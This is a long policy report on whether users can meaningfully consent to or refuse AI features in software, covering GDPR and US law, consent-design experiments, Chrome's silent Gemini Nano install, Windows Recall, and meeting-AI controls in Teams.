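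None of this is law yet. The Council cannot start negotiating until the European Parliament has a position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy, according to *Ranking*, an analysis by the privacy campaign group noyb. By early December the Parliament's talks had paused because of a split in its largest group, the EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a post by Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation that supports the changes. Further delay seems likely.

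### Consent under US law

The US has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and a company usually needs no legal ground to process personal data. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

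In February 2024 the FTC warned that companies that quietly change their terms to allow new AI uses of people's data may be violating the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The case against a default-on assistant is weaker if its maker clearly announces it. There would be a stronger case against a switch labelled "Turn off AI" that only removed an icon, because the label would be false.

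Several states let people opt out, mainly of the sale of their data, targeted advertising and some kinds of profiling. An assistant that summarises its owner's mail may involve none of these. California also treats the contents of email as sensitive information, unless the company is the intended recipient, and lets people limit its use. But a company can still use such data for services that people would reasonably expect from it, and the maker of an email assistant would probably claim this exception.

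California's definition of consent resembles the EU's and excludes agreement that a company obtains through deceptive design. The main difference is that companies need consent less often in California, where many uses of data are allowed until someone opts out.

Consent is a defence to a claim of interception under wiretapping laws. Federal law generally requires the consent of one party to a communication, while California often requires everyone's. Vague terms can weaken a company's defence without making it easy for users to win. In 2013 Judge Lucy Koh let most of a case over Google's scanning of Gmail for advertising proceed because Google's terms did not establish that users had agreed to it. The following year she refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, partly because users had seen different disclosures, so some might have consented and others might not. *Thele v. Google*, the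 case over Gemini in Gmail, failed at an earlier stage because the plaintiffs had not shown an injury.

### Deceptive design and experiments on consent screens

A screen can offer both "yes" and "no" and still push people towards one of them. In 2023 the EDPB published final guidelines on deceptive design patterns in social media, most of which apply just as well to an assistant. They describe six groups of designs:

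- overloading people with requests, information or options;
- skipping, which leads people to forget about data protection or overlook it;
- stirring people's emotions, or steering them visually;
- obstructing people who try to find information or change a setting;
- fickle designs, which are inconsistent and hard to navigate;
- leaving people in the dark through hidden or ambiguous information.

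An assistant that offers "Yes" and "Maybe later", then asks again every week, is an example of overloading.

Most experiments on such designs have used cookie notices. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) showed different versions of a notice to more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors were more likely to respond when the notice appeared at the bottom left of the screen. More of them accepted tracking when they had a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% would allow all third-party tracking if every option were off by default.

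In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues showed different consent notices to 40 people as they browsed. Moving the refuse button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices on the first screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but each participant saw many notices. A banner and a box that blocked the page produced similar rates of consent, so the available buttons mattered more than how intrusive the notice was.

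Whether a higher acceptance rate is harmful depends partly on whether people are content with their choice. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2020) studied this with 150 students. Students who saw a highlighted "select all" button agreed to more purposes and were worse at remembering what they had agreed to. When the researchers reminded them, they regretted their choice more often than students who had not seen the button.

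Wording can have effects of a similar size. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz offered a dubious identity-protection service to nearly 2,000 Americans. About 11% accepted it on a neutral screen, 26% when the design pushed them mildly and 42% when it pushed them hard. In a second experiment that tested techniques separately, confusingly worded questions, hidden information and obstruction were among the most effective.

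Design can also make refusal easier, though results differ. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021), most of the 228 participants in the first experiment accepted cookies whatever the design. In a second experiment with 255 people, designs that favoured the private option led more people to refuse. *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024) tested six banners on 3,947 people in France. Highlighting the refuse button had a substantial effect, and the first banners people saw influenced their answers to neutral banners shortly afterwards. If AI assistants' prompts work the same way, a pushy prompt in one program could make people more likely to agree in the next.

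There is much less evidence about prompts from AI assistants. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked people which data an AI agent should be able to use in various situations. Each person's answers were fairly consistent within a given context, and a model that learned from them predicted later decisions with 85% accuracy. The study did not compare good and bad consent screens, so it provides little evidence of how much design influences people's choices. That influence could be smaller than in cookie studies, because many people care more about their email than about advertising cookies, or larger, because an assistant offers an immediate benefit and cookies usually don't.

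### A poor and a sound consent screen

Suppose the maker of an email program wants to add an assistant that summarises messages and can also remember details from them. The maker could ask for permission in either of these ways.

| Part of the screen | Poor version | Sound version |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Meet your smarter inbox" | "Let the assistant read emails you choose?" |
| Explanation | "We use your data to personalise your experience." | "When you press Summarise, we send that conversation to our servers. We delete our copy within a day and do not train AI on it." |
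| Memory | The same agreement covers it | A separate question, with the switch off: "Remember details from these emails for later answers?" |
| Buttons | A large "Continue" and a faint "Manage options" | "Allow" and "Don't allow", equal in size and side by side |
| Closing the window | Turns the assistant on | Leaves the assistant off |
| Changing one's mind | A switch four menus away | A switch beside the Summarise button, with an option to delete memories |

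The poor version leaves out what the assistant reads and why, and it combines two purposes. A user who closes the window without reading it has "agreed" in the way Planet49's customers did. With the sound version, users can picture what they are agreeing to. Their consent is valid only if the claims about deletion and training are true, and the maker would have to ask again before using the emails for anything else.

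Fewer people would probably agree to the sound version. If the poor version gets more agreement mainly by hiding the refuse button, as in the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, the extra agreement is weak evidence of what people want. In a workplace, consent may not be free even with the sound version. An employer would be safer relying on another legal ground, but could keep the screen so that employees can easily object.

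Asking carefully for consent could also add to the prompts that people learn to dismiss. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its programming assistant, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. This suggests that one more prompt would often add little protection, though it doesn't prove that people approved requests without thinking, since many of the requests were presumably sensible. The Commission had similar worries about cookie banners and wanted its reform to "limit consent fatigue", as White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

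Valid consent doesn't require a prompt for every email or every feature. A maker can leave a feature off and ask only when someone first tries to use it. It can put related purposes on one screen with separate switches. In Machuletz and Böhme's experiment, students who chose among three purposes behaved much like those who saw only one. The maker can also record a refusal and stop asking.

Software could also answer some prompts for the user, as Wu and colleagues propose. A prediction that is 85% accurate can help suggest an answer or decide which requests need attention. But it is not consent under the GDPR, because the person has not indicated anything about that request.

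Refusals are easier to automate than consent, because the GDPR sets conditions only for consent. A user could refuse every assistant at once, whereas agreeing to every assistant at once would be too broad to count as specific consent. The Commission wanted websites to respect a choice that users set once in their browser, but the Council removed this from its position. An operating system could offer a similar setting for assistants.

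## How far a refusal reaches and how long it lasts

A setting that refused every assistant at once would be of little use if the next update cancelled it, or if it covered only the assistants that existed when the person turned it on. A refusal's scope is the set of features, data, purposes and time it covers. Software honours a refusal if nothing within that scope happens from the moment a person refuses until the same person reverses the decision.

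Under this strict definition, a switch that works only after a restart does not honour the refusal until then. Only the person who made a refusal can end it, so an update, a new default or a repair routine cannot. Even a single download or summary within its scope violates the refusal.

### Breadth, persistence and price

The definition leaves open how wide the scope should be. A switch for AI in one program can work and still disappoint someone who wanted no AI on the computer. A switch is broad enough if "off" covers everything a reasonable person would expect from the label, including features the maker adds later. GitHub's "Disabled" option for Copilot meets this standard because an administrator has to approve each future feature. Microsoft's "Enable Copilot" box covers one program on one device. A narrow switch can still be fair if its label makes the limits clear.

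A refusal can end without the user deciding to end it. An update can reset the setting, as happened to some people who had turned off Apple Intelligence. A new device or a reinstalled program starts from the maker's defaults unless the software has saved the refusal elsewhere. Outlook saves its Copilot setting in the user's account, so the refusal carries over for people who sign in. Someone who avoids accounts for privacy reasons has to refuse again on every machine.

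The third test, what else a user loses by refusing, does not follow from the definition. A maker could fully honour a refusal and still take away so much else that hardly anyone kept refusing. Losing the refused feature does not count, since the user asked for that, but losing Gmail's spelling check to keep Gemini out of the inbox does. Chrome's scam detection is harder to classify because it cannot run without the local model. Google did not create that dependency to punish anyone, but a user who removes the model still has less protection.

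### Hanff's audit of Chrome

Chrome's local model, Gemini Nano, has been the most closely documented test of whether a refusal lasts. The main evidence comes from That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, an audit by Alexander Hanff, whom Quartz (2026) describes as a Swedish computer scientist and lawyer.

Hanff found the model by accident during a routine cleanup on 29 April 2026. About 4 GB of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run, were in a Chrome profile on a Mac. He had created the profile, a folder that holds one user's settings and browsing data, on 23 April for automated privacy checks of 100 websites. A script opened a page, waited five minutes and moved on to the next site. Nobody touched the keyboard or mouse, and the script never used Chrome's menus or address bar.

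He then reconstructed the installation from four kinds of record. The first was a log of file changes that macOS keeps and Chrome cannot edit. According to this log, Chrome created the model's folder at 16:38:54 on 24 April. At 16:47:22 it started unpacking the weights, along with a list of revoked security certificates and another routine update, and at 16:53:22 it moved the weights to their final location. The names of the temporary folders showed that Chrome itself, not Google's separate updater, had written the files.

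The second record was a file in which Chrome stores its state. It listed the same model version as the macOS log and showed that Chrome had run a check on the model. It also listed the Mac's graphics memory and a performance rating, so Chrome had assessed the hardware to decide whether the machine qualified. The third was Chrome's list of active feature flags. One flag allowed the background download and another displayed the settings for on-device AI, and Google controlled both through the same rollout. The fourth was the log of Google's updater, which had fetched a small control file containing the location of the model's weights on 20 April, three days before the profile existed.

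The records are consistent and leave little doubt that Chrome installed the model without anyone asking for it. They come from one computer, though, so they don't show how many people received it. An Engadget reporter found the same file on his own Mac (*Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*). Media Bias Fact Check's *Did Google Chrome silently install a 4GB AI model on users' devices?* rated the story "mostly true", noting that not all computers were affected. Hanff's middle estimate of 500 million devices is only an illustration, because Google does not publish a figure.

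What triggered the download is less clear. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that Chrome fetches the model when a website or other application first calls one of the browser's AI functions. In a new profile with scam detection active, a website can also start the download just by checking whether the model is available. Hanff's script was visiting websites with a new profile, so a site's code may have triggered the download. The background-download flag points to another possible cause that needs no website, but the user would not have requested the download in either case.

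### Deletion as an error and as an instruction

Android Authority's *Is Chrome's 4GB 'weights.bin' file spyware?* (2026) reported that if a user deletes the file, Chrome downloads it again after the next restart. Hanff relied on similar reports from Windows users and argued from Chrome's design that the Mac version would do the same.

Chrome may not always have restored the file after a user deleted it. In *Removing the model*, a 2025 discussion on a Google developer forum, a user who had deleted the file asked how to download it again, and a Google employee referred him to the setup instructions. Chrome's behaviour may have changed by 2026, or it may depend on which features are active in a profile.

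A program can restore a component that a user deleted even if no one at the company decided to overrule users. Software often keeps a record of the components it should have, compares it with what is on the disk, and downloads anything missing again. This is useful when a download fails or a disk error damages a file, and it matters for security components such as the list of revoked certificates. But the program can detect only that a file is missing, not whether a fault, a disk-cleaning tool or the computer's owner removed it.

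Deleting the file by hand doesn't change the program's record, so the program treats the missing file as an error. Hanff complains that Chrome treats the deletion as "a transient state to be corrected". A switch in the settings does change the record, which gives the program an instruction to follow.

Chrome can already keep the model off the disk after deleting it. It deletes the model when free space runs low, and Google says Chrome does not download it again until an application requests it. If the reports of re-downloading are right, the model stayed off the disk longer after Chrome deleted it than after users did.

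Deleting the model file isn't always meant as a permanent refusal. Some people delete a large file only because they need the space that day, and a cleaning tool may delete it without their knowledge. If Chrome treated every missing file as a refusal, these people would lose scam detection without realising it. But restoring a file that someone wanted gone overrides their decision and uses another 4 GB of data, while leaving out a file that someone wanted only disables a feature until they turn it back on. Chrome could avoid both mistakes by asking once, at the next start, whether to restore the model.

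Hanff also worries about people with capped data plans, for whom 4 GB could be a month's allowance. The risk is probably smaller than he suggests, because Chrome requires an unmetered connection for the first download. But a laptop on a phone's hotspot may not always recognise the connection as metered.

### Google's switch and Hanff's reply

Google responded on 6 May in a statement to Android Authority, saying it had started rolling out the "On-device AI" switch in February. "Once disabled the model will no longer download or update," it added. According to Particle.news' *Chrome Quietly Installs 4GB Gemini Nano on Some Desktops, Prompting Consent Concerns*, staff at the fact-checking site Snopes tried the switch, and the files did not return while they monitored the computer.

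Two days after Google's statement, Android Authority's *How to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome* (2026) reported that many users did not have the switch yet. To remove the model, they had to open a page of experimental settings, disable two of them, restart Chrome and delete the folder. A later update could still reset the experimental settings and bring the model back.

In a second post on That Privacy Guy, Hanff replied that the law requires an opt-in, so an opt-out misses the point. He also said that Google had shown the settings page only after storing the model on his computer. His audit supports a weaker claim, because one rollout controlled both the download and the settings page, so both would have reached a machine at about the same time. This makes little difference in practice, since a user who had received no notice would probably not have found the opt-out switch within fifteen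 minutes. His criticism applies in full to people who had the model but no switch.

A third post concerned the text beside the switch, which had said that Chrome's local models worked "without sending your data to Google servers". In May Google removed those words and moved the switch to its own section. That Privacy Guy suggested that the claim had been false, that Google was about to change how the model worked, or that its lawyers did not want to defend the wording. He called on Google to explain itself, restore the text if it was accurate and make the model opt-in.

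Another possibility is that Google decided the sentence was too strong a promise, because websites can also use Chrome's local model and send its output to their own servers. In its statement of 6 May, Google still said that the model powered its features "without sending your data to the cloud". Whatever the reason for the deletion, some people may have left the switch on because of that sentence, and Google gave them no notice of its removal.

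Google has since considered letting Chrome wait for a "high-engagement signal" before downloading the model, according to Windows Report's June article *Google Is Testing a 'High-Engagement Signal' Trigger for Chrome's 4GB AI Model*. Windows Report took this to mean that people who never use the AI features would not get the file, but the code comment it quotes does not define the signal. The proposed code change was still under review, kept the old automatic download route and did not add a request for permission.

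Kerns (2026), in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*, reported that by August Google's help page said a computer needs about 20 GB of free space before Chrome will download the model. The page also warned that only the switch stops further downloads, so Google had now documented that it treats using the switch as the refusal. A user who has only deleted the folder would not learn this from Chrome itself.

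Administrators can control the model in Chrome separately, through a policy quoted in a reply to Li's *The LLM has suddenly become unavailable* (2026), a post on the same developers' forum. If the policy is set to "Disabled", Chrome deletes the model and does not download it again. If nobody has set the policy, Chrome downloads the model automatically.

Microsoft's Edge browser has a similar policy, but its settings are confusing. According to Microsoft, an administrator who wants to keep the model out must *enable* the policy and set its value to "Disallowed". If the administrator disables the policy or leaves it unset, Edge downloads the model. An administrator could therefore choose "disabled", believing that this turns the model off, and end up with it on every computer in the company. Once set correctly, the policy takes effect without a restart.

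### Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive

Hanff's legal case rests mainly on the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law behind cookie banners. Article 5(3) requires anyone who stores information on a user's device, or reads information already there, to first inform the user clearly and obtain consent. The requirement doesn't apply if the only purpose of the storage or access is to transmit a communication over a network, or if the storage or access is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user has explicitly requested.

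Article 5(3) protects the device, so it applies even if the information stored there is not personal data. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *Planet49*, the case about the pre-ticked cookie box. A file of model weights can therefore fall under the rule even if it contains nothing about the computer's owner.

Hanff argues that the weights are information and that Chrome stored them on the user's device without the user's agreement. He adds that the exception for requested services does not apply, because the user had not asked for any feature that needs the model and Chrome works without it. He considers this a direct breach, and says it also breaches the equivalent UK rules.

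Consent must be specific and informed, so a general permission given years before an AI model existed is unlikely to cover downloading it. Android Authority suggests that users probably gave Chrome a permission of this kind, to download the files it needs, when they installed the browser.

The outcome depends more on the words "strictly necessary" and on which service the user has requested. Google could argue that people ask for a secure browser, and that scam detection is part of one. But Google does not install the model on computers with too little free space or power, and Chrome still runs on them, which suggests that the model is useful to the browser but not strictly necessary. If the requested service is a single feature, such as "Help me write", the exception is more likely to apply once the user clicks on it. Hanff himself recommends that Chrome download the model when someone first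 uses a feature that depends on it.

Hanff's reading could also cause problems if courts applied it to everything a browser stores. Chrome unpacked its list of revoked certificates at the same moment as the model, and users had asked for neither. If every such file required consent, people who ignored the request would miss protection they need. A court could distinguish the files by what they do. The certificate list protects an existing function, connecting to websites, while the model's weights add new ones. Scam detection would be harder to classify because it is both new and protective.

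His GDPR arguments are weaker. He cites Article 25, the rule on defaults, but storing a model on a disk does not in itself process anyone's personal data. Article 25 becomes relevant when Chrome uses the model on a person's text or the pages they visit, and possibly when it assesses the hardware, if Google can link the result to a person.

No court has tested these arguments on Chrome's model, but France's data protection authority has fined Google over cookies under the French version of Article 5(3). Hanff wrote in his second post that he was preparing criminal complaints in Malta, where he lives. In August 2026, That Privacy Guy's *Posts tagged "google"* still listed only his three articles from May, and none reported a regulator's response.

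### Claude Desktop's browser files

In April 2026 Hanff had made a similar complaint about Claude Desktop, Anthropic's computer app for its Claude models. The Tom's Hardware article *Google Chrome 'silently' downloads 4GB AI model to your device without permission* covers both complaints and reports that he sees them as part of a wider pattern.

Hanff says that Claude Desktop wrote a small file into the folders of seven browsers, including Brave, Edge and Opera, without the user's permission. The file, a native messaging manifest, lets certain browser extensions start a program on the computer and exchange messages with it. Hanff also says that Claude Desktop had no setting to refuse these files and restored any deleted ones the next time it started.

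The title of his original article overstates this by calling it "spyware". A manifest of this kind is about 350 bytes of configuration that collects nothing and has no effect until the browser has a matching extension. But the complaint about persistence is the same as with Chrome, because the program treated a deletion as a fault and reversed it. Breadth is also a problem, because someone who has turned off every AI feature in Brave's settings has not refused a connection that another company's program sets up from outside, and would have no reason to look for it.

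### Firefox, DuckDuckGo and Windows

Firefox has one switch that blocks both current and future AI features, and users can also set features individually. A reply in *AI features seem to be opt-out instead of opt-in*, a discussion on Mozilla's support forum, explains the three states a feature can have. "Available" means that users can see and use the feature. "Enabled" means that they have opted in. "Blocked" hides the feature and removes any local model Firefox has already downloaded for it.

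New features usually arrive with updates, so a switch that covers them only works if it stays set after an update. Blocking a feature in Firefox also removes the model file and turns off the feature in one step. In Chrome, people who deleted the file first found that the feature was still on.

A longtime user started the forum discussion by complaining that Mozilla had promised opt-in AI, but an update had turned the features on and left him to block them. The reply was that the default state, "Available", is opt-in because a feature does not work in that state.

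Mozilla and its critics disagree about what counts as the AI being on. If an "Available" feature processes nothing until someone uses it, then processing is opt-in, as Mozilla promised, and the default is enough for people who want to keep AI away from their data. But the buttons and menu entries appear until the user blocks them, so people who don't want to see AI in the browser have to opt out. They understandably felt misled by the word "opt-in". Mozilla could have avoided the argument by saying whether the word referred to the processing or to the buttons and menu entries.

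DuckDuckGo, which markets its search engine and browser on privacy, says that all its AI features are optional, but it has no single switch for them. Its chatbot, Duck.ai, has one switch in the browser's settings and another in the search settings. Search Assist, which writes answers above the search results, has a menu with a "Never" option. Someone who uses both the browser and the search engine therefore has to change three settings to refuse both features. They lose little by doing so, because each setting removes only the feature it names.

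Windows has been the weakest of the three. In June 2025, a user asked in the Microsoft forum thread *Copilot keeps showing up in microsoft apps* (2025) how to stop AI features from appearing in Windows programs. The user had uninstalled Copilot and disabled it in the registry, where Windows keeps its settings, but still found it in Notepad and Paint. One answer was that Windows had no universal opt-out, that Notepad and Paint had no AI setting for home users, and that updates might bring Copilot back. A Microsoft support specialist added that updates sometimes reset or ignored the relevant settings, and suggested replacing Notepad and Paint with other programs or moving to Linux.

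These two forum answers are not official documentation, and both date from before Microsoft removed Copilot buttons from some Windows programs in 2026. Microsoft chose which programs to change, and it could restore the buttons. Removing them for everybody did not give individual users a way to refuse.

### The products compared

The table applies the three tests to each control. The Windows row describes the position in June 2025.

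| Control | Breadth | Persistence | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome: deleting the model's files | The files only; the features stay on | Many users report that the files return after a restart | Another 4 GB download each time |
| Chrome: "On-device AI" switched off | All features that use the local model, but none that run on Google's servers, such as AI Mode | Google says downloads stop; the files stayed away while Snopes monitored them | Local scam detection |
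| Chrome: administrator's policy set to "Disabled" | The local model, on computers the organisation manages | Lasts as long as the policy does | Local scam detection |
| Firefox: all AI features blocked | Current and new AI features | Designed to cover features that arrive with updates | Useful features that Mozilla counts as AI, such as page translation |
| DuckDuckGo: three separate settings | One feature in one place for each setting | The company's instructions do not mention updates or new devices | Only the feature refused |
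| Windows 11: registry settings and uninstalling Copilot | Some programs; Notepad and Paint kept their AI features | Updates could restore Copilot or reset the settings | Giving up Notepad and Paint to be rid of the AI in them |

Firefox's opt-out reaches furthest, while Chrome's switch covers less but lasts well. The evidence on how long a refusal lasts is thin in every row. Snopes watched one switch for a limited time, and most of the other entries rely on statements from makers or users. There is least evidence on whether a refusal carries over to a new device or a reinstalled program.

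A switch that covers more features also tends to remove more that people like. A reader of foreign news might want no chatbot in the browser but would miss translation. Firefox reduces this conflict by combining one general switch with a setting for each feature. Google could similarly add a general switch to Chrome that also covers its server-based features, with scam detection as a separate choice. A user could then refuse the rest of Chrome's AI and keep scam detection, but the 4 GB model would stay on the disk.

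## Whose refusal counts

A switch that turns off AI features controls only the assistant of the person who uses it, even if it covers every feature and never resets. If someone turns off Copilot in Outlook and then writes to a colleague who uses it, Copilot can still summarise the message in the colleague's mailbox. The sender cannot see the colleague's settings, and the colleague may not know that the sender objects.

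### Who could have a say

The account holder, a workplace administrator and the people who wrote the messages an assistant reads all have some claim to decide. In a meeting, so do the organiser, who chooses the settings, and the participants, who do most of the talking. The maker of another application may also have promised its users some privacy, which an assistant that reads the screen would undermine.

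The GDPR gives some of these people a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests, even if they have no account, but no setting to exercise it. A correspondent would first have to discover that an assistant had processed their message, then work out who was responsible and write to them. The GDPR also exempts what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes, so someone who summarises a friend's email at home generally has no obligations to the friend under it. The exemption does not cover the company that provides the assistant.

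### Three rules for settling conflicts

Under an owner-decides rule, the account holder, the meeting's organiser or the file's owner chooses for everyone. Under an any-objector rule, a refusal by anyone affected stops the processing. Under a strictest-setting rule, the software compares all parties' existing settings and applies the most restrictive.

An objector has to notice the assistant and speak up, whereas the strictest-setting rule also protects people who set a preference once and forgot about it. The rule also allows compromises, such as letting the software write a summary on the device without keeping it. However, it gives defaults a lot of weight. If one email program came with AI off, even users who had never thought about the setting would switch off AI for everyone they wrote to.

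Suppose six people exchange forty emails about a building project, and one of them wants an AI summary. If each person decides for their own copy of the thread, roughly as in Outlook and Gmail, the other five have no say. If any participant's objection binds everyone, someone copied in on a single message could stop the others from using an assistant on the thread, including a person who relies on summaries because of a disability. The software could leave out only the objector's messages, but a summary that omits the email in which the architect raised the price could be worse than none. Applying the strictest participant's setting to everyone would be difficult in practice, because email has no established way to carry a sender's AI preference from one provider to another.

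Objections are easier to accommodate in a recorded meeting than in email. Everyone is present, so the software can ask before it starts, and someone can take notes by hand instead. Emails are already in writing, whereas the AI creates a record of remarks that might otherwise go unrecorded. The owner-decides rule works badly if the organiser is the participants' manager, since few people want to object aloud to their boss. The strictest-setting rule would spare them that, provided the software did not reveal whose setting had kept the AI off. But Teams offers transcription and live captions partly for accessibility, according to SUNY Schenectady's *Disabling automatic transcription and recording of a Teams meeting*, so one participant's objection to AI summaries should not turn off a deaf colleague's captions.

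A shared document usually has an identifiable owner, and people who add to it expect others to read and rework their text. The owner-decides rule is therefore reasonable, especially if contributors can see the AI setting before they type. Under the any-objector rule, a contractor who left two years ago could still block AI use on the file. The strictest-setting rule has the same problem if the software checks every contributor's settings, but it is workable if the setting is attached to the file, as a confidentiality label is.

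None of the rules suits all three cases. An objection deserves more weight when the assistant creates a new record and the software can ask people in time, and less when honoring it would take away someone's means of reading what they already have.

### Windows Recall

With Recall, a Windows 11 feature, the computer's owner decides whether anything on the screen is recorded. Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a "photographic memory" for the computer. It takes a snapshot of the screen every few seconds, and AI models on the machine make the snapshots searchable, so the user can type "red barn" to find a picture they saw last month. The snapshots also include other people's messages, documents and faces if they were on the screen.

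Security researchers objected within days. The first version kept its data in an unencrypted database, and in early June a simple tool called TotalRecall showed that an intruder could easily copy it. Microsoft said on 7 June that it would make Recall opt-in, and a week later it postponed the release for more testing. In September it presented a redesigned version with an encrypted database and an option to uninstall the feature. Testers received a preview in November, and Microsoft released Recall on Copilot+ PCs on 25 April 2025.

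Microsoft says the snapshots never leave the computer and that neither the company nor an employer's IT staff can view them. GeekWire (2026) reported in April that Alexander Hagenah, who wrote TotalRecall, had released a new version of it. He says malicious software running with an ordinary user's permissions can copy the snapshots as they pass through the computer's memory. Microsoft maintains that Recall is safe.

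The move to opt-in protects the computer's owner but not the people who write to them. The feature stores photos and videos meant for a single viewing if just one person in the conversation uses Recall, according to Kaspersky's *Should you disable Microsoft Recall in 2025?* The owner can exclude particular apps and websites, but has to think of doing so. Microsoft also warns that parts of an excluded site can still appear in snapshots, for example in the browser's history.

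Recall's future is uncertain. GeekWire reported that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it and that Microsoft was reportedly rethinking it. Giret (2026) reported in *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand* that by September, Microsoft and PC makers were dropping the "Copilot+" name for the only computers that support Recall. This marketing change does not remove Recall from anyone's machine.

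Microsoft has also tested an app called Context Vault, which stores only what the user chooses to save. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* notes that people would have to install it from the Microsoft Store. Huculak (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* that the company has not announced a release or confirmed any link to Recall.

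An app like this would collect far fewer of other people's messages, because it saves nothing automatically. But the tested version can use AI models in the cloud and could let outside assistants such as Claude read its contents. A saved message could therefore be shared more widely than a Recall snapshot.

### How Signal and Brave blocked Recall

The messaging app Signal encrypts conversations so that only the participants can read them. Recall weakens that protection by taking screenshots of messages after the app has decrypted them for display. In May 2025 Signal began blocking Recall by default on Windows 11 (jlund, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, Signal blog, 2025).

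Windows offered no way to refuse Recall alone, so Signal used a flag designed for digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films. The flag makes every screenshot of a chat come out blank, including the user's own, and may stop screen readers and magnifiers for people with impaired sight from working properly. Users can turn the protection off after confirming a warning. Microsoft itself directs developers to this kind of general block, which makes a window's contents visible only on the monitor.

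The Brave browser uses a more precise method, which blocks Recall but leaves ordinary screenshots and accessibility tools working. Recall does not save private browsing windows, so Brave identifies every tab to Windows as private, according to Sahib in *Brave blocks Microsoft Recall by default*. Sahib gives intimate partner violence as one reason for the change, since an abusive partner with access to the computer could use Recall to search a victim's browsing activity.

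Signal could not copy this method. A browser marks a window as private through a Windows function that describes what kind of text people enter there, such as a password. Microsoft lets that function affect Recall only for programs registered to open web links, so a messaging app would have to register as something like a browser.

The ad blocker AdGuard also began blocking Recall by default and called the idea of background screen captures "unsettling", according to Engadget's *Brave and AdGuard now block Microsoft Recall by default*.

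Signal's block applies only to the computer it runs on, and Signal warns that the setting cannot stop other people from taking screenshots on their own devices. The block still gives correspondents some protection, because it is on by default and most people probably leave it on. But a user who turns it off exposes both sides of every conversation.

### What a proper signal from an app would need

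An app needs a way to signal to the operating system that the user may view and copy a window but AI features may not store or analyse it. This signal would have to be separate from the controls on ordinary screenshots and accessibility tools, and every kind of app should be able to use it. It should also cover AI features added to the operating system later, not only Recall.

Signal and Brave have both asked for controls that any privacy-minded developer could use, and building them looks feasible. Windows already recognises private browser windows, and Microsoft provides separate connections that let companies' data protection software flag sensitive content to Recall.

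Deciding who could overrule the signal is harder. If the app's maker could make the final decision, a bank could stop customers from using an assistant on their own statements, and a software company could block every assistant but its own. The computer's owner should therefore be able to override the signal, as the Signal app and the Brave browser already allow with their own blocks. The drawback is that a correspondent's privacy would then depend on the owner's choice. A message could carry its sender's preference and show it to the recipient, but a determined recipient could always photograph the screen. Even so, the signal would stop software from storing messages that nobody had decided to keep, and such storage is Recall's main danger to correspondents.

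### Meetings in Microsoft Teams

Teams has three main AI features for meetings. Copilot answers questions about the discussion, Facilitator takes notes and responds during the meeting, and Intelligent Recap produces a summary afterwards.

Microsoft at first described an off switch for Copilot as a control for "users", according to *Copilot in Teams meetings*, itelio's copy of a notice updated in January 2026. Only a limited number of customers received that version. In July, Endicott (2026) reported in *Teams now lets organizers easily shut down Copilot, Facilitator, and Recap* that the new controls were for licensed organisers. Microsoft (2026) then postponed the rollout to September, and its notice also gives the controls to licensed presenters.

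The September switch turns off recording and transcription along with the AI, so the AI has no text of that part of the meeting to work from later. This helps if a conversation turns to someone's health, although any notes the AI has already produced remain. In that design, starting a transcription also turned on the AI and the recap, so a group that wanted only a transcript had to accept the AI too.

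Asking for no recording and no transcript is no longer enough to prevent a lasting record of a meeting. In a notice about a change planned for October, Microsoft (2026) describes a recap that Teams generates from the live conversation without saving a transcript. The summary stays in the organiser's online storage for 120 days by default. The feature is meant for organisations whose rules limit transcripts, but it may not serve the purpose of those rules. A participant who is misquoted in the summary has no transcript to check it against.

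In November Microsoft separated Recap from Copilot in Teams, according to Topedia Blog's *Intelligent Recap in Teams can now stay off* (2026). A new meeting option, on by default, starts Recap whenever Copilot starts. Organisers can turn this option off and use Copilot without a summary. However, participants with a Copilot Premium licence can override the organiser's refusal by starting Recap by hand, which also turns Copilot on.

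Microsoft's notice about recaps without transcripts says that participants "cannot change this setting", but a table further down says that those with Copilot licences can. Topedia Blog agrees with the table. It also found that all the meeting AI controls were disabled for a user with Teams Premium, a different licence.

Whether someone can refuse thus depends on what their employer has bought, regardless of how sensitive their words are. A job applicant or a client without a licence can see an indicator that the AI is on. They can say less, leave or ask the organiser to turn it off, but they cannot turn it off themselves. Microsoft's notices mention no way to exclude only one person's remarks. They may also be unable to read the summary, because the notice offers it to attendees with a Copilot licence.

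A fairer design would let any participant pause the AI without being named. One person could then deprive twenty others of a summary, which might be excessive in a public lecture but not in a job interview or a disciplinary hearing. Organisers can turn off automatic transcription in Teams, but SUNY Schenectady notes that a participant may still use a separate transcription tool.

### WhatsApp's chat-level setting

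WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting lets the people in a conversation set a shared limit. *Introducing Advanced Chat Privacy* (2025) says that the setting stops people from exporting a chat, downloading its media automatically or using its messages for AI features. It is off by default, and people have to turn it on separately for each chat.

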